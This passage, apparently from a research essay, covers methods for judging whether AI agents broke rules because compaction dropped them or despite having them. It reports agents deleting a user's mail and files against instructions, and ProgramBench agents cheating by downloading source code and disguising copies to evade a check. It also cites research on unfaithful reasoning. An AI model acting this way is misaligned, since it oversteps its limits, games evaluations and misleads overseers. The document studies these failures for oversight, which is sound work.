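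4. Judge whether the surviving version, which may be a paraphrase, still forbids everything the original forbade.
5. Check that the rule still refers to the right person, action and object, and that its condition points to the right evidence.
6. Date the disappearance by finding the last decision state with a sound version of the rule and the first one without it.

In the last step, the investigator only has to compare the context just before and just after each time the harness or the provider compacts, clears or truncates it. Between these events the context only grows, so no text can disappear. Later events are still worth checking, because a missing rule can return when the agent reopens a file or the user repeats it.

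Losing a fact can explain only what an agent did afterward. Most of the agents powered by Claude Opus 4.6 that cheated on ProgramBench, for instance, did so before their first compaction, so a rule missing from a later summary can't be why those agents cheated.

If several rules applied, Santos-Grueiro calculates the share that reached the model:

$$\text{CSP} = \frac{|P \cap V|}{\max(1, |P|)}$$

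$P$ is the set of rules that applied, and $V$ is the set of rules visible in the decision state. If three rules applied and two of them were visible, the result is 0.67. This measure is useful for comparing harnesses but less useful for a single incident, where the missing rule may be the only one that mattered.

An investigator looking into the deletion of Summer Yue's mail can complete only the first step, because the published material includes neither the requests nor the compaction summary. Yue's statement that compaction lost her instruction amounts to a conclusion about the sixth step.

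### Three invented summaries

In an invented run, the user's first message contains the rule "do not delete release artifacts unless verification Z succeeds". Z succeeds on build 41 at step 60. The agent produces build 42 at step 120, and Z fails on it at step 150. The harness compacts the history at steps 90 and 180. At step 200 the user asks the agent to finish the cleanup, and at step 210 the agent deletes the artifacts of build 42.

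The decision state for step 210 contains the system instructions, the tool descriptions, the summary from step 180 and the messages since then. Suppose the rule could be only in the summary. Here are three invented versions of the relevant passage:

- **Faithful:** "Don't delete a build's release artifacts until verification Z has succeeded on that build. Z failed on build 42."
- **Weakened:** "Run verification Z, then delete release artifacts when appropriate."
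- **Misbound:** "Do not delete release artifacts unless verification Z succeeds. Z succeeded."

| Summary | Original wording found | Keywords found | As strict as the original | Refers to the right build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weakened | No | Yes | No | No condition left |
| Misbound | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

With the faithful summary, the agent deleted the files although an accurate version of the rule was in front of the model, but this doesn't show whether the model used the rule. The weakened summary still mentions Z but no longer requires it to succeed, so the agent could delete the files after a failed check without breaking the rule as written in the summary. The misbound summary preserves the rule word for word, but the success it reports was for build 41.

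A search for the rule's original wording matches only the misbound summary, not the faithful one. A search for "delete", "release artifacts" and "verification Z" matches all three passages, so it doesn't distinguish them.

It is also hardest to tell when the error arose in the misbound version. If the summary from step 90 read "Z succeeded on build 41", the error arose at step 180, when the summarizer dropped the build number. If the summary already read just "Z succeeded", it was accurate until step 120, when the agent produced another build and the unchanged text became misleading. An investigator who compares only the contexts before and after each compaction could miss this, so the fifth step of the audit also requires checking when the objects the text describes, such as builds, changed.

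Santos-Grueiro recommends that rules name a specific repository, type of artifact and verification record rather than "this repo" or "the previous result". A program could then do much of this check by comparing identifiers.

### How reliable the tests of presence are

Researchers can't read every summary when there are thousands, so they search for keywords or ask a language model to judge each one. The results of the experiments on lost rules depend on how accurate these checks are.

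In *Governance Decay*, Chen used both tests, and they agreed on 83% of the episodes they had in common. That is only five points more than a test would get by labelling every episode "dropped", since the judge gave that label to 315 of 405 episodes (78%). Both tests led to almost the same violation rates, which suggests that they are good enough for averages, but one disagreement in six is a high rate for judging a single incident.

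Chen also had three judges from different model families label 81 episodes and took the majority verdict. Pairs of judges agreed on 62% to 83% of the episodes, and one judge labelled every episode "dropped". The majority verdict could therefore be "survived" only if both other judges chose it, which they did in 18 episodes.

The published 83% agreement must be between the two useful judges. Each of them labelled at least those 18 episodes "survived", so neither can have agreed with the all-dropped judge on more than 63 of 81 episodes, or 78%. The 62% is the agreement between the all-dropped judge and one of the useful judges, so a judge that gives every episode the same label, whatever the text, can still reach 62%.

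Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of accidental agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge chooses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Chen's figures imply that one useful judge labelled 50 of the 81 episodes "dropped" and the other labelled 62 "dropped", which gives $p_e \approx 0.56$ and a kappa of about 0.6.

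Wang and colleagues report much better agreement for CONPACT. GPT-5.4 had found the instruction in 25 of the 50 summaries that the human annotator checked. The researchers also had Gemini 3.5 Flash judge these 50 summaries and nearly 2,000 others.

| Study | Tests compared | Cases | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | The two useful judges | 81 | 83% | about 0.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 and human | 50 | 100% | 1.00 |
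| Wang and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash and human | 50 | 96% | 0.92 |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,985 | 98.5% | 0.93 |

The prompt may explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues' judge had to decide whether a reader could recover the rule from the text as an instruction for the session, ignoring whether the assistant obeyed it. Chen's judge had to decide whether the shortened context still implied the rule, which leaves more room for disagreement. Wang and colleagues' cases were probably also easier, because it is usually clear whether a summary includes an instruction to use metric units that was planted in an unrelated history.

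The perfect agreement score is less certain than it looks, because it comes from one annotator and 50 summaries. Even if the annotator and GPT-5.4 disagreed on 6% of all summaries, a sample of 50 would contain no disagreements about 5% of the time.

The judge's question is also narrower than an investigator's. Under Wang and colleagues' prompt, a weakened rule counts as missing only if the assistant could no longer recover it, so a slightly weakened rule can pass. The judge also receives only the rule and the shortened text, neither of which shows that "Z succeeded" refers to build 41, so it would very likely accept the misbound summary.

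Judges also seem to err towards finding a rule that isn't there, as Salle and colleagues' judge did in most of its disagreements with a human. An investigator can guard against this by making the judge quote the passage it relies on. Wang and colleagues used a similar check when they collected constraints from GitHub issues. One model extracted each constraint in two independent passes and settled disagreements in a third, and a program confirmed that the extracted words were in the issue.

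For a single consequential action, a person should make the final decision about whether the fact was in front of the model. Reading a decision state of 100,000 tokens would take several hours, but a keyword search and a judge can find the relevant passages. The person can then compare those passages with the history, which the judge in CONPACT could not do.

### Summaries and reasoning on the provider's servers

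A harness that writes its own summaries can save them as ordinary text, but an outside investigator may be unable to read summaries written by the provider.

OpenAI's servers can compact a conversation once it reaches a set length. They return the result as an encrypted item, which OpenAI describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The developer can save this item and send it back with the next request, but can't read it to check whether it contains a particular rule.

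This compaction can happen in the middle of a response. The server shortens the context and the model continues, so a single response can have two decision states. The encrypted item appears in the output at the point where compaction happened. If the harness saves the output in order, researchers should be able to tell whether a tool call came before or after compaction.

Developers can also request a compaction. According to OpenAI's *Compact conversation*, the request returns all the user's messages in readable form, followed by one encrypted item. An investigator can still find the rule about release artifacts if the user typed it, but if the agent read it in a file, it may exist only inside the encrypted item. With automatic compaction, OpenAI lets developers drop everything before the latest encrypted item to keep requests short. After that, even a rule the user typed may exist only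 in encrypted form.

Claude can also summarize older messages on Anthropic's servers, which return the summary as a block that replaces those messages. Anthropic's overview doesn't specify whether the block contains readable text, so an investigator would have to inspect one. For the version on Amazon's cloud, AWS documents an option, off by default, to pause right after the summary so the harness can save the block before the agent continues.

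When Anthropic's servers clear old tool outputs, they report how many they cleared and how many tokens this saved, but not which outputs they cleared. An investigator who has the full history and the clearing settings can probably work out which ones were cleared, because the servers clear the oldest outputs first and skip those from any tools the developer has exempted.

The model's earlier reasoning causes similar problems. Google's *Thought signatures* describes "encrypted representations of the model's internal thought process", which developers must send back to Gemini 3 models in later requests. Reasoning from OpenAI's models can also be encrypted, according to the API specification quoted in *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. If the model concluded in its reasoning that the artifacts had to stay, that conclusion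 might reach later steps in a form that a text search can't find.

An agent can also lose its reasoning when the user sends a new message. Under one of Anthropic's settings, the servers keep the model's thinking only for the current turn. Tool outputs don't end a turn, so an agent can work for hours and keep all its thinking until the next user message, when the servers clear the thinking from every earlier turn. If the agent had noted only in its thinking that Z failed, the user's request to finish the cleanup would remove that note just before the agent needed it.

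Even a readable summary may not be the exact text the model received. The Agent Client Protocol's *session compaction*, a proposal for how agents should report compactions to the programs that display their work, includes a field for an unencrypted summary, which should match the real one but omit the internal instructions around it. Those instructions can affect how the model uses the summary. Hermes, for example, includes a notice telling the model to treat the summary as background.

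If part of the decision state is encrypted, a search that doesn't find the rule shows only that it is missing from the readable part. The investigator should then record the rule as undetermined rather than absent.

A more indirect test may still be possible. In one of OpenAI's code examples, a program compacts a conversation about a trip to Kyoto and then sends the model the question "Which city is my trip to?" An investigator could send the saved item back to the same model with a neutral question, such as what has to happen before it may delete release artifacts. The question must not restate the rule, since the model could then repeat it. If the answer includes verification Z, and nothing else in the request mentions it, the encrypted item very probably contained the rule. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that the rule was missing, because a model can fail to find a fact that is there,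 so it would make sense to ask several times in different words.

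## Checking that the fact was used, and what follows about intent

An agent can break a rule that was in its context the whole time, so finding the rule in the decision state doesn't show that it had any effect on what the model did. The most direct way to check is to run the same decision many times, with the rule and without it.

### Rules that agents had and still broke

Salle and colleagues tracked users' constraints through compaction in real coding sessions and had a language model judge whether the agent still followed them afterward. Among constraints that became relevant again, agents violated 26 of the 137 that the summary had kept (19%) and 7 of the 24 that it had dropped (29%). The difference could be due to chance, but agents broke many constraints that their summaries still contained.

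In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested how well models follow rules as a conversation grows and the harness removes nothing from the context. Twelve models worked through a scripted debugging session. In the second turn, each model read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five forbade something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a long report, and a program checked it against all eight rules. The longest sessions reached about 35,000 tokens, so the file always fitted in the context window.

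The table shows how often Mistral Large 3 complied, with 30 trials for each turn.

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| No headers | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
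| Never use "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Gamage concludes that models obey prohibitions less often as a conversation goes on but keep following requirements. The abstract gives a fall in compliance with prohibitions from 73% to 33%, but this figure covers only the ban on bullet points. Average compliance across all five prohibitions fell from 95% at turn 5 to 71% at turn 25, and compliance with two of them hardly changed. The pattern also differs between models. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only 2 of 363 trials. Qwen 3.5 complied with four of the five prohibitions at least 93% of the time at turn 25, but ended only 33% of its reports with the required tag.

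It is also unclear why compliance with the rules fell. Gamage attributes this to the model paying less attention to the policy file as more text piles up after it. But adding about 10,000 tokens of tool descriptions in some trials did not lower Mistral's compliance with the ban on bullet points from turn 10 onwards. The model may instead have imitated its own earlier responses. Each response with an incident number is an example of following that rule, but a response without bullet points gives the model nothing to copy, and a single bulleted list is an example of breaking the ban. Gamage acknowledges that his experiment can't separate the two explanations. He also hasn't yet tested prohibitions with real consequences, such as a ban on revealing passwords.

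A model gains nothing by breaking a rule as trivial as a ban on bullet points, so these violations look like lapses rather than defiance. An agent that deletes files despite a rule in its context may have lapsed in the same way.

In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) looked at more consequential actions, those that change the agent's environment. They call a failed action "incomplete" if the agent acted without information it needed, and "overlooked" if the action contradicted information the agent already had. In one incomplete case, the user wanted a payment card deleted from every app, but the agent deleted it from one and never looked into the others.

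The researchers sorted 30 failed GPT-5-mini runs from each of two benchmarks. On AppWorld's simulated apps, 11 failures were classed as incomplete and 10 as overlooked. On ALFWorld's household tasks, 8 were classed as incomplete and 20 as overlooked. A language model labelled the AppWorld runs and a text-matching script labelled the ALFWorld runs, so the two sets are not strictly comparable. Agents tended to overlook information that was many steps back or buried in a long tool output.

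Jiang and colleagues assume that everything the agent has observed remains available to it. This assumption fails once a harness shortens the history, so an investigator has to apply the distinction to the decision state.

To fix this, the researchers added a second model that checks every such action before it takes effect. It can point to conflicting evidence in the history or look up what is missing, and the agent then proposes a new action. On AppWorld's harder tasks, this raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 42.0% to 62.6%. An agent that corrects itself as soon as it is shown the evidence probably hadn't meant to override it. However, the gain also includes cases where the second model supplied new information.

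Good behaviour doesn't prove that the agent used a fact either. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must refund a customer's charge C2 but checks only C1, which happens to have the same amount. The refund is correct, but nothing the agent checked supported it. Likewise, an agent that leaves the release artifacts alone may never have considered the rule. Lin and colleagues point out that a trajectory shows what information was available and what the agent did, but not what the model relied on.

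### Replaying one decision

Counterfactual replay tests this reliance directly. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skill Evolution*, use it to find out whether an agent failed because of the way its harness managed the context. They keep the run up to step $t$ as it was, edit only the text that the model receives, and sample the next action $N$ times from each version:

$$a_t^{(r)} \sim M(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad \tilde{a}_t^{(r)} \sim M(\cdot \mid \tilde{c}_t), \qquad r = 1, \dots, N$$

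Here $c_t$ is the original decision state and $\tilde{c}_t$ is the edited one. Many samples are needed because models choose actions partly at random, so a single rerun could differ by chance. Li and colleagues don't rerun the whole task, because that would take a lot of compute and later steps could diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit.

Take the invented run in which an agent deletes the artifacts of build 42 at step 210, and suppose that its summary had preserved the rule and the failure of Z faithfully. The investigator samples the next action 50 times from the original decision state and 50 times from a copy without the rule. In these invented counts, the agent deletes the artifacts in 12 of 50 samples with the rule (24%) and in 33 of 50 without it (66%). With $\hat{p}_1 = 0.24$, $\hat{p}_0 = 0.66$ and $n = 50$, the difference and its approximate 95% confidence interval are

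$$(\hat{p}_0 - \hat{p}_1) \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}_0(1-\hat{p}_0)}{n} + \frac{\hat{p}_1(1-\hat{p}_1)}{n}} = 0.42 \pm 0.18$$

Removing the rule therefore raises the deletion rate by somewhere between 24 and 60 percentage points. The rule clearly affects the model, but even with the rule present, the model deletes the artifacts about a quarter of the time, as it did in the real run. The counts can't show whether the model missed the rule in that run or considered it and went ahead.

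If the agent had deleted the artifacts in 32 of 50 samples with the rule and 33 of 50 without it, the difference would be 2 percentage points, with an interval from −17 to +21. Fifty samples are too few to rule out a moderate effect, so this result would not show that the rule had none. With 500 samples per version and the same rates, the interval would shrink to about 6 points on either side of the difference.

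When the rule was missing from the original decision state, the investigator restores it instead of removing it. Suppose the rates are again 66% without the rule and 24% with it. If these rates were exact, the chance that the rule would have prevented this particular deletion would be at least

$$\frac{0.66 - 0.24}{0.66} \approx 64\%$$

This is a statement about one action, which the group averages from Chen's removal test can't provide.

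When investigators remove the rule from the summary for a replay, they also have to remove any remark by the agent that implies it, such as "Z failed, so the artifacts have to stay". They have to cut the reasoning that the model wrote just before it deleted the artifacts from both versions, with and without the rule, because the rule might have changed that reasoning. The replay must also use the same model and settings as the original run, which may be impossible once a provider has withdrawn the model.

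The next action may also be too early to show the effect. An agent might list the files first, with or without the rule, and delete them two steps later. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) therefore lets the run continue. It removes one document from a list of ten search results, keeps everything before that step as logged, and has the agent carry on from there. An investigator who uses this method to study a file deletion needs a copy of the environment in its earlier state, since the files in the real one are already gone.

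Another problem with letting the agent continue is that it may do better simply because it got a second chance. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a control for this. The method replaces a suspicious action rather than a fact, lets the agent continue, and compares the outcome with a "placebo" run, in which the original action goes through the same procedure. Any improvement that also appears in the placebo run comes from the restart or from chance. When researchers edit a fact instead, they can use fresh samples from the unedited decision state as the control. These samples also show whether the original action was typical. If the agent deletes the artifacts in only 1 of 50 samples, the deletion was rare, and a replay of this size reveals little about why it happened.

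Restoring a fact may also draw attention to it. A rule pasted in just before the cleanup request is a reminder, which the agent would not have had even with a perfect summary. If the deletions stop, the investigator learns that the model obeys when reminded, but not whether it would have obeyed a rule far back in its context. The investigator should therefore put the rule where it would have appeared in a good summary, in the user's own words.

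A further control is an unrelated rule of similar length in the same place, such as "do not rename the release branch". If that reduces deletions too, the agent has probably just become more cautious in general. (Mehrotra and colleagues used irrelevant values for the same purpose in LACUNA.)

### Sampling the next action after compaction

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, applied repeated sampling to whole compactions. Their agent worked on AppWorld tasks with OpenClaw's compaction method, and one model, MiniMax-M3, served as both agent and summarizer. At each step after a compaction, the researchers built four versions of the context:

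- the full history
- the previous summary, with the messages since then word for word
- the updated summary, which covers those messages
- the previous summary, without those messages

Whatever had happened after the compaction followed unchanged in all four. The researchers sampled 24 next actions from each version without executing them, and measured how far the mix of actions differed from the mix with the full history. The measure is the total-variation distance,

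$$d(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|$$

where $p(a)$ and $q(a)$ are the probabilities of action $a$ under two versions of the context. It is 0 if the agent behaves identically and 1 if the two versions have no action in common. Even two sets of 24 samples from the same context would differ somewhat, so the researchers corrected for this noise.

| Treatment of the recent messages | Distance from full-history behaviour |
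|---|---|
| Kept word for word | 0.149 |
| Absorbed into the updated summary | 0.233 |
| Left out | 0.289 |

On this scale, summarizing the recent messages had about 60% as much effect as leaving them out. The summaries preserved some of the messages' influence on the agent, but perhaps less than half.

These distances don't show why the influence was lost. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the summary may have omitted information, distorted the agent's progress, or retained information that the agent then failed to use, and that their experiments "do not fully separate these causes". In the terms used for standing instructions, the result could come from eviction, weakening or misbinding, or facts that were present but unused. Separating these causes would require checking each summary for the relevant facts, then replaying only the decisions for which those facts had survived intact.

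Another test by Min and colleagues suggests that missing information isn't the whole explanation. They went back to the last decision before the agent finished its task and sampled the next action ten times. With a context budget of 2,000 tokens, the agent finished in the required form in 37.3% of samples with a summary, 60.6% with the full history and 68.1% with plain truncation. Truncation had removed most of the earlier history but left the latest exchanges unchanged. The researchers suspect that an agent recognizes where it is in a task from the sequence of actions and results, which a summary turns into a description. If so, a fact can remain in the text and still have much less influence on what the agent does.

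They also let the agent continue for up to five actions from 590 compaction points, once with the recent messages in full and once with the updated summary. At the first action, the summary led to about 11 more blocked or failed actions per 100 runs. It also led to more repeated lookups, mainly from the second action on. Apparently, the agent first ran into an error and then tried to recover the information it needed.

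### Questions, stated reasoning and internal readings

Replaying the decision requires the decision state and access to the model. Investigators who lack either one have to rely on weaker evidence, most obviously the agent's own answer to a question.

A question asked after the deletion is nearly worthless as evidence of what the model knew if it restates the rule, as Yue's did. It is better to copy the run as it stood just before the deletion and ask the copy a neutral question, as with the encrypted summaries. A correct answer shows that the model can find the rule when a question prompts it to. The cleanup request doesn't prompt it to, so the model may answer the question correctly and still delete the files.

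Agents often fail to act on what they can report. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) describes agents that judged their latest search results useless but rarely stopped searching because of it. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), researchers took 100 cases from ALFWorld in which an agent's reasoning neglected what it had just observed. They measured the agent's belief about the relevant fact before the action, after the action, and after the observation. The action left the agent with a strong but false belief, and the observation barely corrected it, although it was the newest text in the context. The researchers chose only cases where the agent had neglected an observation, so the results don't show how common this is.

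Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an investigator can search it for the rule. The rule's absence is weak evidence that the model didn't use it. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites an experiment in which models used hints in a prompt but mentioned them in fewer than 20% of those cases. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that how well the stated reasoning reflects the real influences also varies with where and how the model receives a cue. A figure for hints in a prompt may therefore not apply to rules in a summary.

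A mention of the rule is more informative, but it doesn't prove that the rule affected the agent's action. According to *Verify Before You Commit* (2026), the plans and reasons that agents give for their tool calls may be plausible justifications after the fact. But *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies in which stated reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed that reasoning to perform well. A model may have to write out its steps to work out which builds have passed Z, but it can delete a folder without writing anything.

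The most telling case is probably one where the agent's reasoning names the rule and recognizes that it applies, but the agent proceeds anyway. *Mind the GAP* uses a signal of this kind to flag runs where the reasoning explicitly mentions a risk and the model still makes a forbidden tool call. The signal relies on a list of text patterns, so it can miss unusual wording, and it works only for models that expose their reasoning. Even a clear match may reflect an error in logic rather than defiance. The agents in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) generally carried out the decisions they stated, but they drew wrong conclusions from their own reasoning. An agent might correctly write down the rule and the failure of Z and then wrongly conclude that deletion is allowed.

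That work also found that the measured gap between stated and actual decisions differed tenfold depending on whether a program guessed the decision from the text or the agent marked it with a tag. Investigators should therefore read the reasoning themselves in important cases.

Automated detectors try to diagnose failures from the trajectory alone. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentScope, which has separate categories for "insufficient context", where the model's input lacked essential information, and "context miss", where the agent overlooked something in its history. This is close to the distinction an investigator needs, but a detector that receives only the full trajectory can mistake an evicted rule for an overlooked one.

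AgentScope's accuracy is also modest. It found the decisive step in 22% to 34% of 58 failed runs from hand-built agent systems, depending on the setup, and in 25% to 78% of 126 runs from automatically generated systems. These figures cover all types of failure and measure only whether the tool located the error, so they don't show how well it recognizes a context miss. Such a detector may help researchers choose which steps to replay, but they shouldn't use its label to decide whether an agent ignored a rule.

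Researchers could in principle avoid relying on what a model writes by reading its internal activations. They can train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read a piece of information from those activations, such as whether a rule against deletion is in force. A positive reading would show that the model represented the rule internally, but not that the rule affected its action. To test that, researchers would have to change the activations and observe whether the action changes, which is another form of replay. Outside investigators can't read or change the activations of most commercial models. Gamage's explanation in terms of attention remains a hypothesis because the commercial services he used don't expose the relevant values.

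### From the results to intent

The table combines the results of searching the decision state for the rule with the results of a replay. "No change" means the confidence interval is narrow enough to rule out a substantial effect.

| Rule in the decision state | Result of the replay | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| No | Restoring the rule stops the action | The missing rule made the difference, and the model tends to obey it |
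| No | Restoring the rule brings no change | The loss does not explain the action |
| Yes | Removing the rule makes the action more common | The rule had an effect, but not a reliable one |
| Yes | Removing the rule brings no change, but a reminder stops the action | The rule was present but unused |
| Yes | Neither removing the rule nor a reminder brings any change | The model overrode the rule or misunderstood it |

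The reminder is necessary because removing the rule doesn't show whether the model didn't use it or considered it and always overrode it. In both cases, the agent deletes the artifacts equally often with and without the rule. A reminder right before the decision makes the rule hard to miss, so an agent that had merely overlooked it should now stop. Drawing extra attention to the rule would spoil a test of restoration, but it is useful here. However, a reminder may also suggest to the model that somebody is watching, and an agent that stops for that reason hadn't necessarily overlooked the rule before.

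How much a violation reveals about a model depends on how easily an obedient model could have missed the rule. Suppose that a model with no rule in mind deletes the artifacts with probability $q$. A model that disregards the rule also deletes them with probability $q$. A model that obeys every rule it notices deletes them only if it misses this one, which happens with probability $m$. The deletion then favours disregard over obedience by a factor of

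$$\frac{P(\text{deletes} \mid \text{disregards the rule})}{P(\text{deletes} \mid \text{obeys rules it notices})} = \frac{q}{mq} = \frac{1}{m}$$

If the rule is absent from the context, $m = 1$ and the deletion favours neither explanation. If the rule is far back in a long context and an obedient model would miss it 30% of the time, the factor is about 3. If the rule comes right before the decision and an obedient model would miss it 2% of the time, the factor is 50.

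These values of $m$ are invented, but researchers could estimate the real one by putting a harmless rule, such as one about formatting, in the same place and counting how often the same model breaks it. Gamage's results suggest using several rules, because the model may miss some far more often than others.

Even a factor of 50 is evidence only that the model disregarded the rule. Further replays can test innocent explanations. If the deletions stop once the context states unmistakably that Z failed on build 42, the agent was wrong about Z. If they stop when the investigator removes a line telling the agent to be proactive, that line conflicted with the rule. The case for a deliberate violation gets stronger as the investigator tests and rules out more of these explanations.

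### When cheating began on ProgramBench

In ProgramBench, the agents' first message contained three rules against cheating, and their summaries lost more of these rules as compactions accumulated. To test whether agents cheated because they had forgotten the rules, Salle and colleagues found the first action in each run that broke a rule, such as a command to download the original program's source code. They then checked whether it came before or after the first compaction, and whether the latest summary still contained that rule.

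| Model | Runs that broke a rule | Before the first compaction | Later, rule missing | Later, rule in latest summary | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The paper's main text states without qualification that cheating began before the first compaction. According to these counts, that is true for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for the two GPT models.

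Compaction can't explain why Claude started to cheat in those 10 runs. It typically broke a rule within about the first 30 of roughly 1,400 steps, when the user's message was still in the context word for word. So Claude either failed to take the rule into account, misjudged what it covered, or overrode it. To find out which, researchers could replay the step before the first forbidden action, once with the rules removed and once with a reminder of them. Salle and colleagues don't report such a test.

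How an agent cheats can also help show whether it meant to. In some ProgramBench runs, agents extracted the original program and disguised or encrypted it to get past a check for copies. An agent that hides a copy has taken the check into account, so it is unlikely to have overlooked the ban on copying. In other runs, an agent without network access reproduced the original's file names and code structure, apparently from its training data. That agent may not have recognized that it was copying. Salle and colleagues count both as cheating, which is reasonable for a benchmark score, but only the disguised copy is strong evidence of intent.

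For the GPT models, most first violations followed a summary that lacked the rule. This is weak evidence of forgetting, because nearly all of their summaries lacked at least one rule, so a violation at a random moment would often have followed such a summary too. Salle and colleagues therefore compared how often agents broke a rule after summaries with and without it, using only the 60 runs with no violation before the first compaction. Between one compaction and the next, agents broke a missing rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and a surviving rule in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). The difference could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.33$).

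All 26 violations were of the ban on internet access. That ban was missing from 79% of the summaries, so even if its absence made no difference, one would expect about 20 or 21 of the violations to follow a summary without it. In fact, 23 did. Forgetting may have contributed to some of the violations, but these data can't establish that it did.

Cheating could also cause the rule to disappear from the summary, since Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent that is already cheating has "little incentive to restate the rule". This can't account for most of the losses, because the summaries lacked 79% of the rules even in the 60 runs without an early violation. The differences between models don't support it either, because Claude Opus 4.6 cheated earliest but its summaries omitted the fewest rules. Within a single model, though, cheating might make a loss more likely.

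Researchers could test the suggestion by taking the history of a run in which the agent downloaded the source code before its first compaction, and writing a second version that replaces the download with permitted work of the same length. The same model would then summarize each version many times. If the suggestion is right, summaries of the original history should omit the ban on internet access more often than summaries of the second version, and the difference should be smaller for the other two rules.

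Such a result would still have an innocent explanation, because any summarizer may treat a rule that has already been broken as obsolete. A third version could attribute the download to a developer who had worked on the project earlier, so that the ban would look just as obsolete but the agent would have done nothing wrong. If the model omitted the ban mainly when it had done the download itself, the omission would be evidence about its aims, which a rule missing from a summary normally is not.
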